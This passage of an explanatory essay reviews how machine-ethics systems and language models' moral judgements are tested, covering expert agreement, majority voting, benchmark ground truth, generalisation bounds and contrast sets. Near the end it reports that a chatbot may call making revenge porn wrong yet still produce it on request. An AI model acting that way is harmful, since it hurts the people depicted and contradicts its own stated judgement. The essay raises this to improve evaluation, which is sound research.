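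GenEth already provides most of what Arnold and Scheutz ask for, since its principles are explicit and readable. Its answers also leave little room for deception, because each is just a choice between two actions. Deception is more of a concern with systems that explain themselves in fluent prose. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing whether a person or the language model GPT-4 had written them. They rated GPT-4's evaluations as better on almost every dimension, including virtuousness and trustworthiness, though these ratings may partly reflect the quality of the writing.

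Verification can't replace the comparison with people either. It can show that a car follows its norm about lanes, but someone still has to judge whether the norm is good.

A test could also compare reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) adapts ETHICS, a collection of moral judgements, so that researchers can compare people's and models' reasons as well as their verdicts. Annotators judge whether an excuse for not doing something is reasonable, then classify it with options such as "impossible to fulfil" and "irrelevant". If someone didn't feed a neighbour's cat because the cat had died, a model that accepts the excuse on the grounds that feeding cats is unimportant reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason. Anderson and Anderson could run a similar test by showing the ethicists which clause decided each question. An ethicist may agree that the car should take over from a driver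 who wanders between lanes, but still reject "lane ≥ 1" as a sufficient reason.

### Asking the public

Experts are so evenly divided on some conflicts that their verdicts can't settle them. A German commission on automated driving, formed in 2016, firmly prohibited distinctions based on age or gender. It also prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but then said that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

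Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, propose using the public as a tie-breaker in such cases. Both Andersons are co-authors. The procedure has five steps:

1. Experts choose the features that may conflict, such as the number of people saved and whether they were crossing legally.
2. Researchers write short dilemmas that cover the combinations of these features.
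3. Members of the public choose an action in each dilemma.
4. The majority's choice becomes the verdict.
5. An ILP program learns a principle from the verdicts, and the researchers also express it as a policy that people can read.

They tried this on 16 dilemmas from the Moral Machine, using about 15,500 answers from about 1,200 people. In each dilemma, a car must hit either one pedestrian or two pedestrians of the opposite sex. One side is crossing legally and the other illegally. Half of the dilemmas involve adults and half involve children.

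In one dilemma, continuing kills two men who are crossing legally, and swerving kills one woman who is crossing illegally. The majority chose to swerve. The scores for "female" and "male" count the people of that sex whom an action saves, minus those it kills. The score for "legal" counts only the people saved, as positive if they were crossing legally and negative if not. "Young" counts the children saved. As in GenEth, the program compares the differences between two actions' scores with lower bounds. It learned that one action is preferable to another if either of these clauses holds:

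- female ≥ −3, legal ≥ −2 and young ≥ −1
- male ≥ 2, legal ≥ −2 and young ≥ −1

Awad and colleagues summarise the public's policy as sparing people who cross legally over those who cross illegally. This is accurate, since the majority did so in all 16 dilemmas, including the eight where it meant killing two people to save one. The single condition "legal ≥ −2" would therefore have been complete and consistent. The conditions on sex and age aren't needed for any of the 16 verdicts, but they change the results in other dilemmas.

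| New dilemma | Result under the learned principle |
|---|---|
| save one man crossing legally, or three men crossing illegally | save the one man |
| save one woman crossing legally, or three women crossing illegally | no preference |
| save one man or two men, all crossing legally | no preference |

Saving the one woman scores 4 lower on "female" than saving the three, so the first clause fails, and the second fails because no men are involved. Nobody voted for this difference between men and women, and the German commission's guidelines would prohibit it. In the last dilemma, the first clause holds in both directions, and Awad and colleagues treat such contradictions as ties. Most people would surely save two men rather than one, but the public never voted on such a choice because none of the 16 dilemmas had both sides crossing legally.

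The readable policy has a different problem, because Awad and colleagues derive it in their April 2020 preprint from verdicts they had invented for an earlier illustration, four of which contradict the public's. Their procedure starts with the strictest possible clause and relaxes it just enough to cover every positive case. The resulting clause also covers a negative case, so it isn't consistent. Applied to the public's actual verdicts, the same procedure gives a clause with "legal ≥ 3", which expresses the majority's policy much better.

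### What a majority hides

A 51% majority and a 95% majority produce the same verdict, so you can't tell from the learned principle which parts of it almost everyone accepts. COMETH avoids this by recording the percentages of blame and support. The result also depends on who answers. The respondents were mostly college-educated men in their twenties or thirties, and Awad and colleagues say a nationally representative sample would be better.

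Following the majority's verdict in each case can also produce a rule that nobody holds. Suppose a third of the public always saves the younger group, a third always saves the larger group, and a third always saves the group crossing legally. The majority will then save whichever group has at least two of these three advantages. A program that learns from the majority's verdicts will learn that rule, although every voter would reject it. Awad and colleagues combine people's answers before their program learns from them, so it has no access to the rules that individuals follow.

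They also warn of a "tyranny of the majority", in which the same minority keeps losing. Blind pedestrians, for example, may cross on red because they can't see the signal. If most voters are sighted and choose to spare people who obey the signal, blind people will repeatedly bear more of the risk. Awad and colleagues rely on experts to prevent such results, which works only if the experts consider blind people when they choose the features or examine the finished principle. Awad and colleagues admit that the choice of features can itself be biased, and suggest involving citizens in it.

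### Is there a correct answer to compare with?

In *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025), LaCroix and Luccioni argue that no test of this kind can measure whether an AI system is ethical. A *benchmark* is a set of test data together with a way of scoring a system on it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A benchmark measures correctness only if its data contain the correct answers, or *ground truth*.
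2. An ethics benchmark therefore needs facts about which actions are right, and researchers have to be able to know those facts.
3. *Moral realists* believe that such facts exist independently of what anyone thinks. Other philosophers believe that moral claims express emotions, reflect social conventions, or are all false.
4. If realism is false, there is no ground truth, and the benchmark measures something else, such as people's preferences.
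5. Researchers aren't entitled to assume that realism is true.
6. Even if it is true, the world contains too many rare situations for any set of test data to represent them all.

They conclude that ethics cannot be benchmarked, and that researchers should instead state which values they want a system to follow and whose values those are.

The Moral Machine is their main example. Its data describe what people say a car should do, which doesn't establish what it ought to do. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, adds that philosophers never meant dilemmas to come with correct answers. In the trolley problem, someone must either let a runaway trolley kill several people or cause it to kill one. Philippa Foot introduced the problem to examine the ethics of abortion. Comparing people's reactions to different versions helps show which details matter to them, but not which reaction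 is correct.

The argument is convincing against the claim that a high score proves a system is ethical. A company could make that claim in its advertising, and customers might then trust the product too much. But premises 3 to 5 don't show that benchmarking ethics is impossible. If philosophers disagree about whether moral facts exist, they should also disagree about whether anyone can measure a system's agreement with those facts.

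The rest of the argument depends on premise 6, which applies to every benchmark. No driving test includes every road, but failing one is good evidence that somebody drives badly. LaCroix and Luccioni reply that rare moral errors can do far more damage than rare errors at chess. That is a good reason not to trust a system just because it passes a benchmark, but it doesn't make the benchmark meaningless.

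In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) find that most studies of language models' moral competence still compare verdicts with a ground truth, and they recommend assessing reasonableness and consistency instead. But a model can be consistent and wrong, and somebody has to judge what is reasonable, so the evaluation would still depend on agreement with people, this time about reasonableness.

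### Cases on which experts agree

Anderson and Anderson argue, against the view that all value judgements are relative, that ethicists agree about many particular cases and are especially likely to agree about how machines should treat people. The outside ethicists agreed unanimously on 17 of the 28 questions.

LaCroix and Luccioni come close to accepting agreement as a standard when they discuss unicorns. A vision system can learn to label pictures of unicorns correctly, even though unicorns don't exist, because people agree on what a unicorn looks like. LaCroix and Luccioni say morality is different because researchers who benchmark ethics claim to measure something objective. That objection would no longer apply to Anderson and Anderson if they claimed only that their principles match what ethicists agree on.

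People can agree and still be wrong. Doctors once widely agreed that they should hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient, and a rule set that recommended this would have passed a test based on their consensus. A biopsy can later show that a panel of radiologists misread a scan, but a moral verdict can be checked only through further argument and further cases.

Cases that people agree on are more useful for finding errors in a rule set than for showing that it is right. People with very different views about the nature of ethics can agree that a car should brake for a pedestrian, and a rule set that gives a different answer contains an error on almost any view. A rule set that matches the experts on the agreed cases may still be wrong where the experts share a mistake or in cases nobody thought to test.

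### Conformity to a stated theory

A tester could avoid the question of truth by choosing an ethical theory and checking whether the system follows it. This is straightforward with JEREMY because Bentham's theory gives one correct total for each action.

Other theories are harder to use as an answer key. In one version of the trolley problem, a bystander can divert the trolley from five people to one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push somebody off a footbridge into its path. A utilitarian would normally save the five both times. A follower of Kant would refuse to push, because pushing uses a person merely as a means. Whether a follower of Kant would divert the trolley is less clear. LaCroix and Luccioni cite the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's argument that diverting it also uses the one person as a means. A tester would have to settle that dispute before marking a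 "Kantian" answer right or wrong.

*Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate moral reasoning in AI, finds that no existing resource systematically records which principles each theory endorses, how they apply in different contexts, or what counts as applying them correctly. Each benchmark builds its own version of a theory, so a system's scores on two tests of the same theory may differ for reasons unrelated to the system.

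The approach works worst for Ross's theory, which MedEthEx is based on. Ross denied that any formula determines what to do when duties conflict, so his theory can't supply correct answers for the cases the program is supposed to learn from. Conforming to a theory also doesn't make a verdict right, since JEREMY follows Bentham perfectly when it recommends killing one patient to save five.

### Several groups instead of one

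To find out whose values a system follows, testers can compare it with several groups and report the result for each. Dyoub and Lisi do this in fEDM+, which checks their care robot against the models of a patient advocate, a clinician and a hospital ethics board. Each model contains a ranking of the ethical principles, the acceptable action at each level of risk, and a threshold for how closely the robot has to agree.

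| Risk to the patient | Patient advocate | Clinician | Ethics board |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 50% | accept | accept | accept |
| 50% to just under 60% | try again later | try again later | try again later |
| 60% to 70% | try again later | try again now | try again later |
| above 70%, up to 80% | try again later | try again now | try again now |
| above 80% | try again now | try again now | try again now |

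For the sample patient, whose risk was 63.1%, no single action could satisfy all three. The robot chose the clinician's action, but its similarity score was too low to satisfy even the clinician.

The low score has little to do with ethics, because Dyoub and Lisi's formula reduces to how strongly the robot recommends the action a stakeholder expects. The published scores equal products of the rules' certainty factors: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for trying again now, and 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 for trying again later. Dyoub and Lisi suggest raising one factor from 0.9 to 0.95 and another from 0.7 to 0.9. If the scores are such products, the clinician's score would rise to 0.855, just above the threshold of 0.85, while the other two would rise only to 0.63 and still fail. The robot's action would then pass one of the three checks, even though the action itself would not have changed.

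Dyoub and Lisi's definition of validity requires at least one stakeholder to agree with the robot about each patient, and the robot's weighting of the principles to fit that stakeholder's ranking. The stakeholder who agrees can differ from patient to patient. A robot could side with the clinician about one patient and with the patient advocate about the next, even if both patients had the same risk. It could also side with the clinician every time, however often the patient advocate objected.

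The stakeholders' models are more useful for finding where people disagree. According to the table, the three models differ only when the risk is between 60% and 80%. A hospital could let the robot act on its own when the risk is outside that range and have it call a nurse when the risk is within it. This would follow Anderson and Anderson's view that machines shouldn't decide where there is genuine disagreement.

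But other people may still disagree about a case on which these three agree. MedEthEx's ethicists held that when a man refuses a life-saving antibiotic on religious grounds, his doctor should accept the decision. None of the three stakeholders' models contains a rule under which the robot would accept such a refusal. If the long-term consequences of missing the medicine count as high, the robot would try again immediately under both the patient advocate's rules and the ethics board's rules, whatever the man's state of mind.

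## How far do rules learned in toy scenarios generalise?

Toy scenarios let researchers check things they could never check in a hospital. MedEthEx's refusal dilemma has only 18 possible cases, so its designers could have asked ethicists about every one. Errors are also easy to trace to a clause, a score or a training case, whereas on a real ward the fault might equally lie in the diagnosis or in an option nobody considered.

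Researchers can also plant a rule in an artificial scenario and see whether a program finds it, as Findeis and colleagues did with a preference for cats and lemon ice cream. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) planted two rules at once to see which one language models would pick. In one set of examples, a user repeatedly chooses between two tools for analysing legal contracts. The chosen tool always avoids harming people and adapts to its users, while the rejected tool always corrects its past errors and treats every user alike. The user may care about avoiding harm or may just like adaptable tools. The test question separates these two explanations by offering one tool that avoids harm but doesn't adapt, and another that corrects errors and adapts.

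Six of the eleven values in the test are Ross's duties. Across nine models, the newest from April 2025, the prediction followed the value in only 30% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. Extra examples didn't help, as the figure was 31% with the fewest examples and 30% with 20 or 40. Telling the models to follow the underlying value raised it only to 33%.

The examples support both readings equally, so following the surface feature isn't strictly a mistake, and newer models may behave differently. The lack of improvement with more examples is to be expected, because if two rules agree on every example, 40 examples give no more reason to choose between them than five do. The test needs an invented user because nobody would know which rule a real person had followed when making their choices.

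When a learned rule set leaves its toy scenario, several things can change:

- The features and options stay the same, but they occur in new combinations.
- A feature matters that isn't on the designers' list.
- An option is available that the scenario didn't include.
- Nobody has extracted the features, so the system has to find them in text or sensor data.

### New cases of the same kind

Learning theory gives a partial answer for new combinations of familiar features. Shaw and colleagues quote a bound on how many training cases a program needs:

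*m* ≥ (ln|*H*| + ln(1/*δ*)) / *ε*

Here *m* is the number of cases, |*H*| is the number of rule sets the program could learn, *ε* is the highest error rate we would accept, and *δ* is the risk we would accept of ending up with a higher one. The reasoning behind it is short:

1. A rule set that is wrong on more than a share *ε* of cases fits one random case with a probability below 1 − *ε*. It fits *m* random cases with a probability below (1 − *ε*)^*m*, which is at most e^(−*εm*).
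2. There are at most |*H*| such bad rule sets, so the chance that any of them fits all the training cases is below |*H*|e^(−*εm*).
3. Setting this to at most *δ* and solving for *m* gives the bound.

The three lower bounds in a MedEthEx clause can take nine values each, so there are 729 possible clauses and about 729⁴ rule sets with up to four clauses. For an error rate of at most 10%, with 95% confidence, the program needs

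*m* ≥ (4 ln 729 + ln 20) / 0.1 ≈ (26.4 + 3.0) / 0.1 ≈ 294

random cases. MedEthEx had four, and its designers picked them by hand. The same calculation for GenEth's driving principle, with five clauses and 18,225 possible versions of each, gives 521 cases. GenEth had six.

The bound gives a sufficient number of cases but not a necessary one, so it doesn't prove that four or six were too few. It holds whatever the true rule is and however badly the program chooses among the rule sets that fit. A more careful count lowers it from 294 to 262, because the order of the clauses doesn't matter and each set of clauses can be counted once. In the refusal dilemma, asking about each of the 18 cases once would leave no errors. Shaw and colleagues also say that far fewer cases may be enough in practice, although nobody can guarantee this without knowing more about the possible rules.

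Hand-picked cases can be more informative than random ones, but the guarantee doesn't cover them. The first step of the argument works only because a random case has a fair chance of exposing any bad rule set. Suppose ethicists supplied 294 cases, and every patient in them had made a fully autonomous decision. "Always accept the refusal" would fit all 294, but judging by MedEthEx's own principle, it would be wrong for seven of the 18 kinds of patient. Choosing only cases with a consensus, as Anderson and colleagues did, could similarly hide errors by leaving out the hard cases. Their four patients may still have been a good choice, but the reason to think so is the ethicists' understanding of the dilemma, since the bound doesn't apply to hand-picked cases.

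The guarantee also requires correct verdicts, a true rule in *H*, and new cases from the same source as the training cases. Shaw and colleagues assume uniform sampling, in which every possible case is equally likely, but some kinds of patients and traffic situations are more common than others. An error rate also counts all mistakes equally. Drivers rarely swerve to avoid a child, so a principle that steers the car back towards the child could still have an error rate far below 10%. Reducing the permitted error rate to 0.1% raises the requirement for MedEthEx to about 29,400 cases. Shaw and colleagues concede that collecting enough cases may be harder than writing the rules by hand, which learning was meant to avoid.

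No method can generalise without some assumption about which rules are plausible. Once four of the 18 verdicts are known, there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 ways to fill in the other 14. If all were equally likely to be correct, MedEthEx would get seven of the 14 right on average, the same as random guessing. The *no-free-lunch theorem*, which Shaw and colleagues cite, extends this result to learning methods in general.

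MedEthEx avoids the problem because its clauses contain only lower bounds, so doing better on a duty never counts against an action. This assumption alone settles the 12 verdicts that follow from the training cases by common sense. It also rules out one of the four combinations of verdicts for the other two patients, since a doctor who should press a patient to prevent mild harm should also press one to prevent severe harm. That leaves only three of the 16,384 possibilities. Most of MedEthEx's success on new cases therefore comes from a moral assumption that its designers built in and that some philosophers reject.

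### When a feature changes sides

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of *moral particularism*, holds that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case can count for nothing in another, or even count against it. Suppose you borrow a book and then discover that the lender stole it from a library. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but Dancy thinks that here it is no reason at all, not even a weak one that the library's claim outweighs.

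Pleasure can count in favour of one act and against another. If a prison guard enjoys humiliating a prisoner, most people would say the enjoyment makes the act worse. JEREMY, the program based on Bentham's theory, would count the guard's pleasure in favour of the act. GenEth could make the same kind of mistake, because it turns every feature into a duty to maximise or minimise that feature. More cases wouldn't help as long as each feature always counts in the same direction.

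Generalists, who think that morality consists of principles, can reply that the features in these examples are just badly described. They can say that the rule should be to return things to their rightful owner, and that only innocent pleasure should count. With these revisions, each feature again counts in the same direction in every case. GenEth's users can revise a rule this way by adding a feature, and a logic program can include an exception, such as "return the book to the lender, unless the lender stole it". So Dancy's examples are a bigger problem for fixed weights and one-directional duties than for default rules.

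The particularist can answer that there will always be more exceptions. In an example from Plato, a friend lends you weapons, goes mad, and then asks for them back. The friend is the rightful owner, but you shouldn't return them. Generalists will revise the rule again, and it's hard to see how either side could prove whether the revisions must eventually end.

For learned rules, when a revision is made matters more than whether a final version exists. People can add an exception only after somebody has thought of it or something has gone wrong. If a park bans vehicles, for example, an injured person there can't wait for somebody to add an exception for ambulances. Szabo and Modgil (2025) use this example in *Accounting for Context* to argue that a machine should rely less on rules in unfamiliar situations. They cite the philosopher R. M. Hare's view that people should reason from first principles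 in such situations. An ambulance driver can do this because she knows that the ban exists to protect people on foot. MedEthEx's four clauses don't include a purpose that a program could reason from.

Another of Szabo and Modgil's examples shows that reasoning from first principles can also go badly wrong. A small firefighting robot is in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of scarce insulin. Its rule is to go where someone is in immediate danger, so it should save the patient. If it calculates consequences instead, it predicts that the blockade will continue and that dozens of diabetics may need the insulin, so it saves the insulin and the patient dies. With more time and computing power, it would have found that the blockade would probably end soon.

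A machine that stops applying its rules in unfamiliar situations also has to detect when a situation is unfamiliar. MedEthEx couldn't detect this if the man who refused the antibiotic were contagious, because his three scores would stay the same.

People respond to features that a typical list would omit. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) took 302 dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule for a good reason, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They changed the context in up to three ways while keeping the available actions the same. One version spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, so that the hostages became "your family".

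Sauter and Schirmer gave the dilemmas to 22 language models and gave 20 of them to 132 people. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. People did too, but by different amounts for different changes:

| Change to the dilemma | Average shift in people's answers towards breaking the rule |
|---|---|
| the victims are close to the decision-maker | 12.2 points |
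| the text describes their suffering vividly | 10.5 points |
| the text spells out the benefits | 8.3 points |

Most of the models reacted most strongly to the benefits, which had the smallest effect on people. How often a model agreed with people on the original dilemmas also did not reliably predict whether it shifted on the same dilemmas as they did. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the survey on 65% of the originals, and the correlations between its shifts and people's ranged from 0.28 to 0.50, depending on the type of change. OpenHermes, an older model, agreed on only 35%, but its correlations were 0.52 for benefits and 0.61 for suffering. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation below about 0.45 could easily be due to chance, so the ranking of individual models is uncertain.

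A rule set learned from the original dilemmas, with the number of lives saved as a feature, would treat strangers and relatives alike. It would fail to predict some people's answers about relatives, but that doesn't make it wrong. Many people think a police officer shouldn't be more willing to kill for their own family than for someone else's. The survey shows that closeness affects judgements, but people still have to decide whether the rules should take it into account.

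### When there is another option

In one of Szabo and Modgil's examples, people judge a simulated dilemma about a self-driving car in a narrow tunnel. The car can drive on and kill three pedestrians, or swerve into the wall and probably kill its passenger. Suppose people say it should swerve. A real tunnel might be wide enough for the car to scrape along the wall, which could injure the passenger and seriously injure one pedestrian. Szabo and Modgil argue that swerving into the wall may then be more than morality requires, even if it remains the best option for a utilitarian. But it may not be the best option even for a utilitarian, since a probable death seems worse than two injuries. People in the simulation compared swerving only with driving on, so their judgment doesn't settle whether swerving is better than scraping along the wall.

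A principle like GenEth's could compare the third option with the other two if someone had scored it, though the comparisons might form a cycle, as they did for the doctor who could press, compromise or accept. But the car must first generate the third option, and a rule set that only ranks options doesn't help it do so.

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents 98 trolley-style dilemmas on a grid, in which the program has to act one step at a time instead of choosing from a list. A simulated robot can move in four directions, wait, or interact with something next to it by pulling a lever or pushing a person, an animal or another robot. It earns 100 points for reaching its goal and loses one point per step. A separate score measures how well it follows a list of norms ranked by importance.

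In one scenario, a trolley will kill five people unless the robot does something. Pulling a lever diverts the trolley towards three others, and pushing a bystander onto the track stops it at the cost of that person's life. Two norms apply, one against causing harm by a personal act such as a push, and one in favour of minimising deaths. The higher-ranked norm has a weight of 200 and the other a weight of 1. Rosen and colleagues' formula then gives these scores, out of a maximum of 1:

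| What the robot does | Deaths | Score if avoiding personal harm ranks first | Score if minimising deaths ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| pulls the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| pushes the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Under the first ranking, a robot that lets five people die scores 0.995, and saving two lives would add only 0.002. A robot can therefore score close to 1 even if it lets people die whom it could have saved without breaking the more important norm.

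The published results also need careful reading. In a version where the robot can also sacrifice itself, a program trained only to reach its goal scored 0.192, while one that also lost points for violating the norms scored 0.996. A robot that moved at random scored 0.955, only slightly less than the second program.

A program can do well in a simple scenario and much worse in a complicated one, even when the norms haven't changed. Under a ranking based purely on harm, the program that lost points for violations scored 0.935 in the standard dilemma with one switch, but 0.786 in a more complex scenario that requires a series of decisions. A second method, which tries to keep violations below a fixed limit, fell from 0.890 to 0.470.

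The designers supplied these norms, so MoralityGym tests whether a program follows norms, not whether it can learn them from cases. A researcher could replace the designers' list with a learned rule set and see how the robot acts on it. The scenarios would still be toys, containing only tracks, levers, trolleys and potential victims.

### When nobody has extracted the features

In practice, a person or program has to produce MedEthEx's scores from a conversation and a medical file. If a program got each of three scores right 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, all three would be right in 86% of cases. Some errors would be harmless, but for the man who refused the antibiotic, a one-point change in the autonomy score reverses the recommendation.

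Past programs that judged raw text could do very well on a standard test and still miss details that mattered. In *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, Fitzgerald (2024) tested a small classifier trained on the narratives in Moral Stories. It judged 99.55% of the original test items correctly. Fitzgerald then made a *contrast set*, a set of cases with small edits. In this part of the test, the edits changed the right answer. In one story, Fitzgerald changed the cigarettes a child gives her classmates to candy cigarettes.

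The classifier's accuracy on 188 such edits was 51.58%, compared with the original 99.55%. Every edit reversed the right answer, so a classifier that ignored them all would have scored close to zero. When the edit changed only an object, as with the cigarettes, it got six out of 23 right. Fitzgerald also misled the classifier by inserting false verdicts, such as "Sam behaves morally by shooting the man who took his parking space", and accuracy on those stories was 77%. Swapping names and genders caused no errors in 324 stories. Fitzgerald wrote the edits alone, and other people might dispute some of the new labels.

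Recent language models read such texts much better. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) examined whether tests inflate models' scores by pointing out the moral features for them, and compared such tests with scenarios full of irrelevant detail. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, using 1,000 scenarios and eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models listed the morally relevant features of each scenario, first as written and then with added noise, such as an emotional story about something else, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat.

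To compare the two lists, Kilov and colleagues converted each feature into a vector, a series of numbers that represents its meaning. They matched each feature with the closest one on the other list and averaged the similarities, on a scale where 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. The models' averages were between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for pairs of unrelated scenarios. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what the list was about. A much smaller model's average fell to the level of unrelated scenarios under several kinds of noise, so the measure can detect failures.

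However, stable lists aren't necessarily correct. Kilov and colleagues point out that a model that gave the same generic list for every scenario would look perfectly stable. An average can also stay high when one decisive feature is lost, such as the fact that the patient's infection is contagious. If nine out of ten features have a match at 0.86 and the closest match for the tenth is at 0.61, the average is still 0.835.

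A written scenario contains only what its writer has noticed. Someone who writes "a toddler is standing at the top of the stairs" has already picked out the most important thing in the room, while a household robot gets an image in which the toddler is a few hundred pixels among furniture and toys. Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan (2026) argue in *Benchmarking Machine Ethics* that tests should also check whether the machine can pick out what matters. It has to work out from its sensors that its options are to protect someone's privacy or raise the alarm, as well as judge which is better.

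### What a stronger test would contain

Dennis and colleagues describe machine ethics as a field "characterised by toy examples". The field has produced a few collections of test cases, including crowd-sourced dilemmas, conflicts faced by robots that care for elderly people, annotated text adventures and a simulated energy grid. Dennis and colleagues don't know of anyone using these collections outside the teams that made them. Researchers therefore can't tell whether one team's rule set is better than another's.

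They also think the field spends too much effort on dilemmas. Most people considering a self-driving car want to know whether it drives safely, not how it would choose between two groups of victims. In *Evaluating Machine Ethics*, a set of slides for a talk, Dennis proposes "moral competence" as one category of test, alongside trade-offs between values, justified rule-breaking, privacy, and choices between people, animals and property. Another advantage of testing basic competence is that people mostly agree on the answers.

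For a learned rule set, the most useful addition would be a random sample of new cases from the place where people want to use it, judged by people who had no part in the training. This costs much less than learning with a guarantee. Once the rule set is fixed, |*H*| is 1 and ln|*H*| is zero, so the bound shrinks to

*m* ≥ ln 20 / 0.1 ≈ 30

If MedEthEx's principle correctly judged 30 randomly chosen cases of patients refusing treatment at a hospital, the hospital could be 95% confident that the principle's error rate there was below 10%. Anyone who revised the principle after a failure would need to test it on 30 new cases. Ruling out an error rate above 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 cases, all judged correctly, so testers should also search for rare cases in which a mistake could kill someone.

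Each case should come with variants, including some where a small edit should change the verdict, such as making the patient's infection contagious, and some where it shouldn't, such as changing the patient's name. A rule set that gives the right verdict on the original but not on the variants probably relies on the wrong feature. Some cases should also include a third option, or require the system to suggest one, such as calling another doctor.

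Testers should run every case twice, once with the scores that experts assigned and once with only the medical file or the sensor data. If the system fails only on the second run, the problem may be how it reads the case rather than the rules. If it fails on both, more accurate sensors won't help.

The test should check what the system does as well as how it judges. Dennis and colleagues point out that a chatbot may correctly classify making revenge porn as wrong and still make it when a user asks. The right answer can also depend on whether a robot acts itself, for example by handing out medicine, or only advises a person who makes the final decision. For contested cases, they recommend accepting a range of answers and giving credit for the system's reasons.

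Finally, other teams have to be able to use the test. GenEth compares duties, JEREMY adds up pleasure and a language model takes text as input, so each case would need a description that people could convert into all these forms. Language models also change while their names stay the same, so Dennis and colleagues want testers to record the date, the version and the full set-up, and to repeat the test later.
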